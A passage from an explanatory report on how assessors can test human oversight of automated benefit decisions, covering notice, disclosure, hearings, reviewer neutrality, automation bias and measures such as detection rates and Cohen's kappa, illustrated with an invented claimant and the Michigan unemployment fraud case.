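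The agency could post notices to claimants' online accounts. But the system also searched old claims, some from 2007, and many of those claimants had presumably found work long before and had no reason to check their accounts. Bridge Michigan describes one of them, Jason Doss, who discovered that the agency was about to garnish his wages for a supposed debt of $84,000. He had closed his account years earlier, so he would have missed any notice there. He said that nothing came by mail either, although he had updated his address each time he moved. The agency's log might well show a notice to Doss, and that entry could be accurate even if he never had a chance to reply.

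Claimants sued in 2015 over the seizure of their pay, tax refunds and other assets without due process. Seven years later, the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle the case (Michigan Attorney General, *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud*, 2022). A judge gave the settlement preliminary approval (Michigan Attorney General, *State of Michigan Announces Court Approval of the Bauserman Unemployment Insurance Agency*, 2023), and final approval followed on 29 January 2024.

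Most of the people falsely accused got nothing from this settlement. Early in the case, the Detroit Free Press' *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system* estimated that there were between 27,000 and 50,000 of them. It also reported that only people whose money the state had taken since September 2012 could join the lawsuit. The final terms were narrower, with a cut-off of 9 March 2015 according to a newspaper report in the AI Incident Database. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, counts about 3,000 plaintiffs. MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024) quotes the judge congratulating the lawyers on full compensation for everyone they could represent within the limits set by the state's Supreme Court.

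Even these payments depended on people answering their mail. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Claimants in Bauserman case against UIA must return signed release* (2024) says that 377 potential class members had to return a signed release by a court deadline of 19 August 2024 or might lose their payment. The agency had separately announced $20.8 million in refunds. Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* reports that Democratic legislators said some accused families had by then lost their homes or gone bankrupt.

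An older rule from California sets a better standard for notice. From 1968, a county planning to withhold a welfare payment had to give whatever notice it had reason to believe would be effective, "including, if necessary, a home call". The U.S. Supreme Court (1970) quoted the rule in *Wheeler v. Montgomery*. Few agencies could visit everyone today, but the hypothetical agency could try several methods in turn. If Marsh had not opened an online notice within a few days, the agency could send a letter. If the letter came back, it could telephone her before stopping the payment. The assessor would then look for a record of each attempt and ask what the agency did when all of them failed.

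### Whether the person learns that a system was involved

The invented agency wrote to Marsh that a staff member had checked the decision. This was true, but it would lead her to think that an official had looked into her circumstances and found against her. If she knew that a program had compared a payroll total with a limit, she would have a better idea of what might have gone wrong, and might ask which month the program had assigned the wages to. She would also have a reason to look for legal rights that apply only to automated decisions.

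The assessor should read the actual letters, because many organisations disclose their systems only in a general privacy statement that people affected by a decision are unlikely to read. Another good test is to show the letter to a few claimants and ask them who or what decided the case. The assessor can also call the helpline about a test claim and ask whether a computer played a part. Staff may not know, or they may give the agency's official position that a person always decides, which still misleads the caller.

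A sentence about "automated tools" fails this test if the reader cannot tell from it what the system did. Marsh needs to know that the system compared her recorded income with the limit and recommended the suspension. The explanation test covers how much more she needs to know to challenge the result.

### Whether she has a usable channel and enough time

The leading American decision on when a benefits agency must hear people is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). Twenty New York City residents sued because officials had stopped their welfare payments, or were about to, without a hearing. The city then introduced a procedure that required a caseworker with doubts about someone's eligibility to discuss them with the recipient first. If a supervisor agreed that the payments should end, the city sent the recipient a letter with its reasons. She had seven days to ask a higher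 official to review the record, and she could add a written statement. If she lost, the payments stopped at once, and only then could she have a full hearing with oral evidence and witnesses.

This was far more than Marsh receives in the invented case, and the Court still found it inadequate. It held that a recipient must be able to put her case orally to the person who decides, and to question witnesses against her, before the payments stop. The timing mattered because an eligible person may have nothing to live on while she waits, and searching for food and rent leaves her less able to fight the decision. State rules required the later hearing within ten working days and a decision within another twelve, a total of more than four weeks, and officials conceded that they did not meet these limits.

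The Court allowed the first hearing to be informal and did not require a trial. The city did not have to provide a lawyer, but it had to let the recipient bring one. An agency that preferred to hold only one hearing could keep paying the recipient until the full hearing was over.

New York's officials had argued that most people do not challenge the end of their payments, so it was cheaper to stop payments first and hear the few who objected afterwards. The Court accepted that earlier hearings would cost more and that the city would probably never recover money paid to ineligible people in the meantime. But it thought that prompt hearings and better use of staff could limit the expense, and that the recipient's need outweighed the remaining cost. Justice Hugo Black dissented, objecting that the government would have to keep paying people it did not owe and that the Constitution gave judges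 no authority to require this. He also expected officials to respond by investigating applicants for longer before paying them anything. That is a serious worry because it would shift the hardship from current recipients to applicants. An assessor who finds good hearings before suspension should therefore also check how long new applicants wait.

*Goldberg* also explains why writing does not suit everyone. The Court considered written submissions unrealistic for most welfare recipients, who lacked the education to write effectively and could not get professional help. A letter also gives the writer no chance to learn which points matter to the decider and adapt her argument. When a case depends on whether someone is telling the truth, the Court thought writing "a wholly unsatisfactory basis for decision". The caseworker could not safely speak for the recipient either, because the caseworker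 had usually gathered the evidence against her.

A telephone call might suit Marsh's case better than writing, even though the case depends on a payslip. The invented agency has told her only that her income changed, so she might write back that she has not taken a new job and enclose a bank statement, which would confirm that the money arrived in March. In a call of perhaps two minutes, a caseworker could mention the payment from her former employer, and she would say that it was back pay.

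American courts have not required an oral hearing before every kind of benefit is stopped. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the claimant relied on *Goldberg* when he sued to have his disability benefits restored until he had a hearing, but the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him. The Court reasoned that those benefits did not depend on financial need and that the decisions rested largely on medical reports, which doctors can supply in writing. An assessor can use the same distinctions without treating either case as a rule for every country. There is stronger reason to let a person speak to someone before a decision takes effect when waiting would harm her more and when the dispute depends more on her own account of what happened.

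The assessor can test whether a channel works by using it. With the agency's agreement, the assessor could set up test claims, submit the same payslip by post, through the website and at an office, and record how long each copy takes to reach the case file. Telephone logs show how many callers give up before anyone answers. Channels tend to fail because of mundane problems. The website may reject a photograph of a document or require a reference number that appears only in a letter the person never received, and the helpline may close before the person finishes work.

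The assessor should count the time from the day the person receives the notice, not from the date printed on it. If the invented agency allows seven days from the printed date, and the post takes three days each way, Marsh has one day to find the payslip and reply. New York also gave seven days' notice, and the Court declined to call that too short in itself. But the city combined the notice with a personal conversation, which the Court thought was probably the most effective way to communicate with recipients.

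Michigan has since improved its instructions. In *Michiganders benefit from UIA reforms inspired by pandemic era lawsuit* (2025), the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency lists online coaching sessions and plain-language guidance on protests and appeals among changes that followed a separate case. These should help people who know they have something to appeal. An assessor could check this by giving a few claimants the instructions and watching them try to file an appeal.

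### Whether she can add facts the system never had

Suppose Marsh gets through and sends the payslip. The invented agency's system has fields for the amount she received and the date of payment, but none for the months in which she earned the money. If a clerk attaches the payslip to her file and runs the system again, it will recommend suspension again, and nobody will have considered her evidence even though the agency accepted it.

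Juan DeJesus, one of the plaintiffs in *Goldberg*, lost his payments because he refused counselling for drug addiction. He said he did not use drugs. An official could not have settled that point by checking attendance records, because attendance mattered only if DeJesus needed counselling. The city restored his payments the day after he filed his complaint, but nothing in the court record showed that anyone had decided whether he used drugs, so he could have lost them again over the same dispute. When an agency resumes a payment, an assessor should still check whether it decided the disputed fact.

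The assessor can sample case files in which people submitted documents, and check whether a reviewer opened each document before deciding and whether it led to a corrected record or a reason for setting the system's output aside. Opening a document does not prove that the reviewer considered it, so it is worth adding a test with paired claims. The assessor submits two test claims that are identical except that one includes a payslip showing back pay, which should change the result under the invented agency's own policy. If both claims end in suspension, people can submit facts but those facts do not affect the decision.

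Reviewers may also refuse new facts because the agency has told them to check only whether the system applied its rules correctly to the data it had. The assessor should therefore read the reviewers' instructions too.

### Whether she reaches someone who must answer

The Court in *Goldberg* required the decider to rely only on the legal rules and the evidence from the hearing, give reasons, and indicate which evidence supported them, but it did not require a long opinion. An assessor can also accept a few sentences if they address what the person said. The assessor could take fifty files in which claimants raised a specific fact and lost, and count how many of the replies mention that fact. Claimants who lost make the better sample because those who got their payments back have less need of an answer. Standard paragraphs that would fit any case are a common failure, and the assessor can easily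 spot them by reading several replies side by side.

A reply can address the payslip even if the person who wrote it has no power to resume the payment. The assessor should therefore ask for the written rules on who may reverse a suspension, and then for recent cases in which those people did so. The invented agency, as first described, would have neither to provide, because its helpline staff could not reopen a case. In other organisations, staff may be able to pass a complaint to the team that runs the system, but this helps only if someone on that team has to reply by a set date.

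Doss had once received a hearing that met this standard. He disputed the payments before a human administrative law judge and won on appeal, but years later the agency apparently demanded the same money. The assessor should check that the result of a successful challenge reaches the records the system uses, or the person may have to win the same argument again.

### Three experiments on feeling heard

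A satisfaction survey is cheaper than these checks, which take time, but it can replace them only if people who feel fairly treated have usually had a real chance to be heard. Psychologists have tested what that feeling depends on, and their results give good reasons not to rely on it.

*Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), by E. Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, reports a laboratory experiment in which 179 undergraduates worked towards a goal set by the experimenter. Some could give their views before he set it, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, but those who spoke after the goal was fixed still rated it fairer than those who had no say. The students' sense of control over the decision explained only part of why speaking raised their ratings. They had little to lose, so the experiment cannot show how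 a claimant with rent to pay would feel about speaking too late. It does show that a higher fairness rating need not mean that the speaker had any influence.

In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) asked whether a hearing has the same effect when a machine decides. Their first experiment had 1,710 participants, chosen to resemble the US population. Each read one story about John Smith, who wanted a refund for a camera, bail or a lighter sentence. John lost in every story, but the researchers varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether he had a hearing and whether anyone could follow how the decider had reached the result. In the algorithm's hearings, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words for the algorithm to consider.

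Participants then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. A hearing raised the rating by 0.297 points on average, and replacing the human decision-maker with an algorithm lowered it by 0.466. A second experiment, with 5,086 participants and only the bail story, gave similar figures of 0.287 and 0.578. The effect of a hearing was small: in the second experiment, it was roughly a sixth of the standard deviation of individual ratings, which the standard errors imply was about 1.8 points. A hearing raised the algorithm's rating about as much as the human's, and the researchers found no reliable difference between the two increases.

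Chen and colleagues also tried to explain why people preferred the human. The belief that John had felt able to voice his arguments seemed to account for only 2.0% of the gap, compared with 27.3% for beliefs about thoroughness and 29.3% for beliefs about accuracy. They acknowledge that these percentages rest on strong statistical assumptions. If the percentages are roughly right, a fairness rating largely reflects what people believe about things they cannot observe. Participants trusted the algorithm less even though they had read that both it and the human were highly accurate.

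*Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment closest to the subject of human oversight. The researchers showed 267 people a story in which a bank's system rejects Kim's application for a loan to pay for either a house or a holiday. They varied the loan's purpose, whether the bank explained the decision, whether a human oversaw it and how Kim could contest it. This produced 24 versions, with about 11 readers each.

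The option to contest the decision clearly raised perceived procedural fairness. It accounted for 14% of the variation in ratings that remained after setting aside the other factors (partial eta squared = .14). The researchers found no evidence that human oversight had any effect (p = .95). In a further analysis, the data were about seven times as likely if oversight made no difference as if it did, which is moderate evidence that it made none.

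This result fits the distinction between checking an output and reconsidering a decision. In the story, a bank employee looked at a case only when the system's confidence was low, and Kim never spoke to that employee. In their comments, 75 of the 267 participants asked for more human involvement, and some wanted applicants to be able to talk to someone at the bank. Perhaps they valued human contact and saw that the employee did not provide it. A more active overseer might have made a difference, though earlier research on human involvement is mixed. Yurrita and colleagues cite one study in which public employees thought a human and an algorithm together were fairer than an algorithm alone, and another that found no evidence of this. They also cite an experiment in which no appeal design improved perceived fairness.

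The effect of contestability also needs careful interpretation, because one of the seven items averaged into the procedural fairness score was in effect about whether Kim could appeal. The option to contest raised ratings on that item most. The researchers also looked separately at whether participants thought Kim had a voice and could influence the outcome. The table gives the average answers on a scale from −3 to 3.

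| What the participant read | Kim had a voice | Kim could influence the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Kim cannot contest the decision | −1.84 | −1.69 |
| Kim can object and add information, and the same system reconsiders | −0.81 | −1.21 |
| A different person decides again, using the information Kim already gave | −0.65 | −1.30 |

All six averages are negative. Participants considered the procedure fairer when Kim could contest the decision, but on the whole they did not believe Kim had a voice or any influence. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

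### What a satisfaction survey can diagnose

Participants' procedural fairness ratings for the two ways of contesting the loan decision did not differ significantly. For Marsh, the two would differ a great deal, and either could fail her. Under the first, the agency would accept her payslip and run the same comparison again. Under the second, a new person would review her case without the payslip and see the same sum in March. Half of the participants read nothing about how the bank had used Kim's information, so they had little basis for judging which way would help more. People who answer an agency's survey are often in the same position, because they seldom know what the agency did with what they said.

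This is one reason a hearing that can't change the decision can still score well. Another is that people may value being heard for its own sake, like the students who spoke after the goal was set. So an agency could raise its scores by making a friendly phone call after each suspension, without changing any decision.

An agency that judges itself by survey scores also has a reason to keep its automated system out of its letters to claimants. Participants in both of Chen and colleagues' experiments rated the same procedure lower when an algorithm made the decision. An agency's scores may therefore fall when it starts telling claimants plainly about its system, even though its notices have improved.

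Surveys are most useful to an assessor for locating problems. Specific questions work better than a general one about fairness, as the low scores for voice and influence in the loan experiment suggest. An agency can ask people when they first learned of the decision, whether they managed to send everything they wanted to, and whether the reply mentioned it. It can then compare the answers with its own records. If every letter was logged as sent but a third of respondents say they never received one, the discrepancy is worth investigating, even though some of them may have forgotten. Repeated surveys can also show whether a redesigned letter or a longer deadline made a difference.

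The agency has to draw its sample from everyone whose payment it stopped. A survey of people who used the appeal service would miss those who, like Doss at first, don't know they have a debt. The agency may have the wrong address for these people, which makes them hard to survey as well as to notify. A low response rate among them is a warning that notices may not be reaching them either.

A serious reply to all this is that felt fairness matters in itself. Chen and colleagues suggest that it may, and that if people consider a process without a hearing less fair, this is already a reason to offer more hearings. They also point to research linking felt fairness to compliance with the law. The 1990 experiment supports the reply in one respect, because the students who spoke too late preferred speaking to silence without needing to believe that they could change the goal. It would be condescending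 to tell them they were mistaken about what they valued.

An assessor can accept this and still keep the two findings separate. An agency that must refuse a payment under a clear rule does better to hear the claimant out than to send a form letter, as long as it does not pretend the rule is open to argument. But Marsh is entitled to her payment. A sympathetic conversation with someone who cannot restore it might make her feel better treated, but if she mistook it for an appeal, she could miss the deadline for a real one.

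## Testing whether the reviewer is neutral

Suppose Helen Marsh's payslip reaches someone who can resume her payment. That person's manager may want suspensions to stand. The person may also trust the system more than the payslip, or may have accepted the same explanation from another claimant the day before and reject it from her. Anyone assessing neutrality therefore needs to find out whether the reviewer has a stake in the result, whether the reviewer defers to the system, and whether reviewers treat similar cases the same way. Each question needs its own evidence, because a reviewer with nothing to gain can still defer to the system, and reviewers who all defer to it will treat similar cases the same way while repeating its mistakes.

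### Whether the reviewer has a stake in the result

A reviewer's stake in the outcome can be much smaller than a commission on every payment stopped. Suppose the invented agency judges its first reviewers by how many files they close and how much money their suspensions save. A reviewer who telephones Marsh closes fewer files that day, and if Marsh is right, the call saves no money. The assessor should read the targets, appraisal forms and bonus rules, and work out how a reviewer who overrode a wrong suspension would fare under each.

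Even if the reviewer's pay is neutral, the consequences of a mistake may favour one decision over the other. If managers query every decision to keep paying someone but never query a suspension, approving the suspension is safer for the reviewer. The assessor can count the queries that followed each kind of decision. It may also help to compare override rates just before a monthly target falls due with those earlier in the month, though the mix of cases could also change over the month.

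Staff may favour their employer's interests even without a bonus for doing so. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 professionals in recruitment and lending for *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, a European Commission study of both fields. The interviewees generally put their employer's perspective ahead of challenging its norms. Interviews with 13 volunteers cannot show how common this attitude is, but they give an assessor good reason to ask what reviewers think their employer wants.

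Outside pressure can also affect a reviewer's neutrality. According to *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a study of American criminal courts, judges in pretrial hearings cited risk scores selectively to justify punitive decisions while coping with heavy caseloads and public scrutiny. A judge who cites a score only when it supports detention is not deferring to it. When a reviewer's reasons cite scores, an assessor should check whether the reviewer also mentions scores that weigh against the decision.

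For the appeal reviewer, the main question is who employs her. In *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the U.S. Supreme Court allowed a welfare official with some earlier involvement in a case to hear it, as long as the official had not taken part in the decision under review. The assessor should treat that as a minimum and also ask who appoints, appraises and can dismiss the appeal reviewer, and whose budget pays when she restores a benefit. Employment outside the agency does not guarantee neutrality, because a contractor who hopes to renew a contract with the agency has a stake too. If the agency assigns appeals at random, the assessor can compare how often each appeal reviewer reverses a decision and check whether those who reverse most often still get cases.

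### Whether the reviewer defers to the system

Automation bias can lead people to follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or to overlook a problem the system did not flag (an error of omission). The invented agency's first reviewers mainly risk errors of commission, because they see only the claims that the system recommends for suspension, and not those of claimants whom the agency underpays.

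How often people follow wrong advice varies a great deal. In an experiment reported in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 1,592 members of the American public followed incorrect advice in 9% of trials, and cadets at the West Point military academy did so in 3.9%. Both groups more often discounted correct advice, a mistake known as algorithm aversion.

Expertise may explain some of the variation. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. This is encouraging for agencies with experienced staff, but those staff also need a reason to use their expertise.

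Reviewers also need an easy way to override a recommendation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. The assessor should therefore count the steps needed to approve a recommendation and to override it. If approval takes one click and an override takes a written justification and a supervisor's signature, reviewers may approve files they doubt. The agency could reduce the difference by asking for a short reason in both cases.

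The order in which reviewers see information also matters. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which people relied less on a system's advice when they had to decide before seeing it. This supports the Dutch regulator's suggestion that reviewers decide some cases before seeing the system's recommendation. When watching a reviewer work, the assessor should note whether the recommendation appears before the file.

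Recording a preliminary decision also lets the agency measure deference directly. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a sample, saw an AI system's estimate and could then revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, following the advice moved their estimate across a 25% threshold. The change corrected an error in 29 of these and introduced one in 38, so by this measure the advice did slight harm on balance.

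The researchers calculated an automation bias rate of about 7% (38 of 560 assessments). But the 560 include assessments in which the advice was right and could not have misled anyone. An agency that wants to know how often its reviewers give in to wrong advice should calculate the rate only from cases in which such advice contradicted a correct preliminary decision. That rate will usually be higher.

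Language models add a further difficulty because their fluent explanations make their advice seem more credible, as *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out. The results in medicine are mixed. *AI Consilium* (2026), which tests language models on medical second opinions, describes a 2026 randomised trial in which AI advice improved clinicians' diagnoses compared with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. But clinicians working with the AI were not clearly better than the AI alone. If the invented agency gave its reviewers a model that wrote a paragraph of reasons for each suspension, it should test whether they still caught wrong recommendations when the paragraph was persuasive.

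### The Commission's experiment with professionals

Before the interviews, Gaudeul and colleagues ran an experiment on how professionals use a system's advice. They first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, as a test of job performance, and decided how much of a loan they would repay. The researchers used the results to train two versions of a recommendation system for each task. The "generic" version used gender and nationality, and favoured men and Germans. The "fair" version did not use gender or nationality.

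The researchers then asked 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third worked without a system, a third with the fair one and a third with the generic one. The professionals earned more if an applicant they chose had done more sums or repaid more money.

Even when the system most strongly favoured an applicant, participants chose that applicant about 55% of the time, little more than chance. They followed the fair system no more often than the generic one. Departing from the recommendations cost them money. Lenders with the generic system received 110 points on average from the applicants they chose, and would have received 120 had they followed every recommendation. This comparison may overstate the benefit of following the system, because the researchers had no separate group of applicants on whom to test it.

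In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The recommendations still influenced their choices somewhat, but participants who said they had relied on the system were no more likely than the others to have followed it. An assessor therefore can't rely on reviewers' own accounts to establish whether they defer.

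### Two teams with the same override rate

Suppose two teams at the invented agency each review the same 10,000 recommendations, of which 500 are wrong, and each overrides 300. Their approval rates are the same, but the assessor can tell them apart with two other rates:

Detection rate = wrong outputs overridden ÷ all wrong outputs

False override rate = correct outputs overridden ÷ all correct outputs

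| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all outputs overridden | 3% | 3% |
| Wrong outputs overridden | 250 of 500 | 15 of 500 |
| Correct outputs overridden | 50 of 9,500 | 285 of 9,500 |
| Detection rate | 50% | 3% |
| False override rate | about 0.5% | 3% |
| Wrong suspensions that take effect | 250 | 485 |

Team B overrides wrong recommendations at exactly the same rate as correct ones. Its 300 overrides covered 15 wrong recommendations and 285 correct ones, which is what picking 300 files at random would produce on average. After its review, 5% of the suspensions are wrong, the same share as without any review.

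The assessor needs both rates because a team could reach a detection rate of 100% by overriding every decision. At the invented agency, a false override means someone keeps receiving money she is not entitled to and may later have to repay. That usually does less harm than a wrongful suspension, so the agency could reasonably accept several false overrides for each error caught. It should decide roughly how many before it sees the results.

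Some official guidance treats frequent agreement with a system as a sign that its decisions are really automated. Green (2021) objects in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that more overrides do not help if people override the wrong cases. Team B is an example, since it would meet any override target that team A met.

### Finding out which outputs were wrong

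To calculate either rate, the assessor has to know which recommendations were wrong, but errors that nobody noticed will not be in the agency's records. The assessor can get this information by planting errors or by having other people decide a sample of cases again.

To plant errors, the agency adds test files with wrong recommendations to the reviewers' normal queue and makes sure that no result reaches a real claimant. If it plants 60 and the reviewers catch 30, the detection rate is 50%. The 95% interval, which shows the uncertainty from testing only 60 files, runs from about 38% to 62%. That interval is narrow enough to distinguish these reviewers from team B, but not from a team that catches 60%. Narrowing the margin to five percentage points either way would require nearly 400 planted errors.

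It also needs many test files with correct recommendations, because false overrides are rare. In 600 such files, team A would override about three and team B about 18.

The planted errors must resemble the real ones. Suppose 30 of the 60 test files contain another person's date of birth and the other 30 contain back pay like Marsh's. If the reviewers catch every wrong date of birth and miss every case of back pay, their overall detection rate is 50%, but it is zero for someone in Marsh's position. The assessor should therefore report the rate for each type of error, and take the types from complaints and successful appeals. As with other monitoring, the agency has to explain the tests to its reviewers, and it should not punish individuals for the results.

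In blind re-decision, experienced caseworkers decide real cases again without seeing the recommendation or what the first reviewer did. They can re-decide all 300 of team A's overrides and a random tenth of its 9,700 approvals. If they find that 250 of the overrides corrected an error and 25 of the 970 sampled approvals were wrong, the agency can estimate that team A missed about 250 errors and caught 250, a detection rate of about 50%. Because the number of missed errors is estimated from a sample, the true rate could plausibly be from about 40% to 60%.

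The second group of caseworkers can make mistakes too, so two of them should decide each case separately and a third should settle any disagreement. These caseworkers also need permission to contact claimants. If they see only the file, they will approve Marsh's suspension as the first reviewer did, and the agency will count the suspension as correct.

### Whether reviewers treat like cases alike

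The agency can test consistency by giving the same files to two reviewers who work separately and do not see the system's output. The percentage of files on which they agree can be misleading. If each picked 3% of the files at random for continued payment and suspended the rest, they would still agree on about 94%, almost always because both had chosen suspension. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, allows for this:

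Kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If the two reviewers agree on 97% of the files, kappa is only about 0.5, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The assessor should then read the files the reviewers disagreed on. If most involve back pay, the agency's policy may be unclear, in which case retraining one reviewer would not solve the problem.

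Reviewers who agree with each other can still share a prejudice. To test for this, the assessor can give reviewers pairs of files that differ only in a detail that should not matter, such as the claimant's nationality. The Commission's experiment shows why this is worth doing even when the system seems fair. Participants tended to favour women when they had no system to help them. The fair system removed this preference but did not change German participants' bias against Italians. The generic system moved choices towards men and Germans, although Gaudeul and colleagues had told participants that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Their two accounts differ on whether the generic system produced an overall bias against women or only reduced the bias against men.

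The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports that conclusion for people who choose between strangers based on six characteristics. It is weaker evidence about staff who can examine a full file and must give reasons.

A system can also change the standard that reviewers apply to everyone. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2020) tested this with 2,140 online participants who were not professionals. Half considered pretrial detention, and half considered government loans for home improvements. The researchers wanted to separate a risk score's intended effect, changing how risky a person seems, from a possible effect on how much weight people give to risk compared with liberty or help for poorer applicants.

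Some participants therefore estimated each person's risk, and others made the decisions. Within each group, some saw a score and some did not. The researchers used the average estimate for each defendant or applicant as the decision-makers' perceived risk. They then modelled the chance of a negative decision (detention or a refused loan) using the perceived risk, whether participants saw a score, and the interaction between the two. If scores had changed only the estimates, people who perceived the same risk would have made the same decisions with or without a score.

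Seeing a risk score changed how participants weighed risk. In the loan task, participants who saw a score were more cautious at every level of perceived risk. In the detention task, they reacted more strongly to increases in perceived risk. Green and Chen simulated the consequences for more than 4,000 defendants and loan applicants and estimated that the change in weighing, apart from any change in the risk estimates, reduced government aid by 8.3% and increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%.

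The participants had little at stake, and real judges may behave differently. Green and Chen reply that earlier research has found many of the same biases in judges and financial professionals. Their result also shows a limit of the agreement test, since two reviewers who both see a score may agree with each other and still be stricter than they would have been without it.

An agency can detect such a change by withholding the score in a random selection of cases and comparing the decisions made with and without it. Researchers have done this in a real court with the Public Safety Assessment, which scores defendants' risk of missing court dates or committing new crimes. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) sets out the method. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports that showing the scores had little overall effect on judges'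 decisions. An agency should therefore run its own test before assuming that its reviewers behave like Green and Chen's participants.

### Consistency and individual judgement

Complete agreement is not always desirable. Green describes a long-standing dilemma in which officials who deal with the public must apply the same rules to everyone but also respond to individual circumstances. When judges in Virginia began to receive risk scores for sentencing, they were lenient towards young defendants despite the defendants' high scores. A judge might reasonably think that youth makes a person less blameworthy, even if it also makes her more likely to reoffend. If the only aim is to prevent crime, however, this leniency looks like a failure to use good information.

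Marsh's case doesn't need that kind of judgement, because under the invented agency's policy every reviewer should reach the same result once she produces the payslip. But suppose another claimant, Daniel Reid, reports his hours a week late because his father was dying, and the policy excuses lateness for "good reason". Two careful reviewers might disagree about whether his reason was good enough, without either making an error that could be counted in a detection rate. The assessor should separate cases like Reid's from cases like Marsh's before calculating the rates.

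In cases like Reid's, the assessor can check whether reviewers give consistent reasons. A reviewer who excuses Reid should write down why, in terms that could apply to someone else, such as the serious illness of a close relative. A colleague who later refuses a similar claimant should then have to explain the difference. Over time, however, reviewers may come to treat the recorded reasons as a complete list and be reluctant to help a claimant whose situation is not on it. Allowing for unusual circumstances means accepting some inconsistency, but an agency that does so should at least check that the exceptions do not mostly go to people who resemble the reviewers.

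Green would settle much of this before anyone reviews a file. He would rely mostly or entirely on the algorithm when it is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion, and he warns that too much human involvement could make decisions worse. If a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, he would leave it entirely to people. On that view, the agency should correct the back-pay rule in its program and save its reviewers' time for people like Reid.

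### Green's objection to oversight rules

Green argues more broadly that governments should stop relying on human oversight as a safeguard. He examined 41 laws, proposals and policy documents, and found little evidence that people can provide the oversight they require. Governments can easily satisfy rules against solely automated decisions by adding a nominal reviewer. Other rules leave the final decision to an official's discretion, but in the research he cites, people often override recommendations in the wrong cases. American judges, for example, frequently reject recommendations to release defendants.

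The most demanding rules require "meaningful" oversight by someone who understands the system and weighs all the relevant information. Green objects that explanations can make people trust wrong outputs more, and that automation bias persists after training and explicit instructions to check. Another problem is that agencies adopt algorithms because they predict better than staff do, then expect the same staff to recognise bad predictions.

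Green also argues that these rules do harm by making flawed systems look safe. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that the score is useless if it isn't allowed to change any sentence, and that if it is allowed to, it raises all the concerns that the judge's discretion was supposed to address.

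Oversight rules also shift blame to the people with the least power over the system. After police in Detroit arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the technology companies blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed sloppy investigation. But the chief and the companies had chosen to introduce the system, and the chief had said it was wrong 96% of the time.

Several field studies found that scores affected officials' decisions less than expected, so deference is not inevitable. This answers only part of Green's case, because officials who ignore a system do not necessarily correct its errors. A better counterexample is *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), a study of child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who, as Green acknowledges, overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

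His evidence also applies less to reviewers who learn something new. In the Commission's experiment, participants saw the same characteristics as the system. In Green and Chen's, they saw the same characteristics plus the race and gender of defendants. Both experiments therefore tested how people use a system's advice when they have little or no extra information. An appeal reviewer with Marsh's payslip has an easier task, because she only needs to read the dates on it, not judge the quality of a prediction. Green also objects that review after the decision may come too late and that many people will never ask for it, but these are problems of delay and access, not of the reviewer's ability.

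The claim that oversight rules legitimise bad systems is harder to assess. Green supports it with examples such as Loomis and Detroit, which show officials using human involvement to defend a system. These examples do not show how many agencies would have rejected or improved their systems without the rules. Green also proposes more than removing the reviewers. He would require an agency to justify in writing its use of an algorithm, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and to obtain approval through a public process before it starts.

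An assessor can ask for that evidence even where no law requires it. The invented agency could have tested its system for a month on planted errors and old files, without stopping anyone's payment, and learned whether its reviewers worked more like team A or team B.

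## Testing whether the explanation lets a person challenge the decision

An assessor can judge an explanation by whether a claimant who has read it can tell if the agency got a fact wrong, applied the wrong rule or ignored a circumstance that matters. If the claimant finds an error, she should also know what evidence would prove it. She can then send the appeal reviewer a specific objection. Otherwise, she may only be able to write that the decision is unfair, which gives the reviewer little to investigate.

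A good explanation also helps people whose cases were decided correctly. Most of the invented agency's suspensions are correct, and a clear letter would save many claimants a pointless appeal. An assessor should therefore check who appealed before counting a fall in appeals as a failure of the explanation, or a rise as a success.

### Rewriting Helen Marsh's letter

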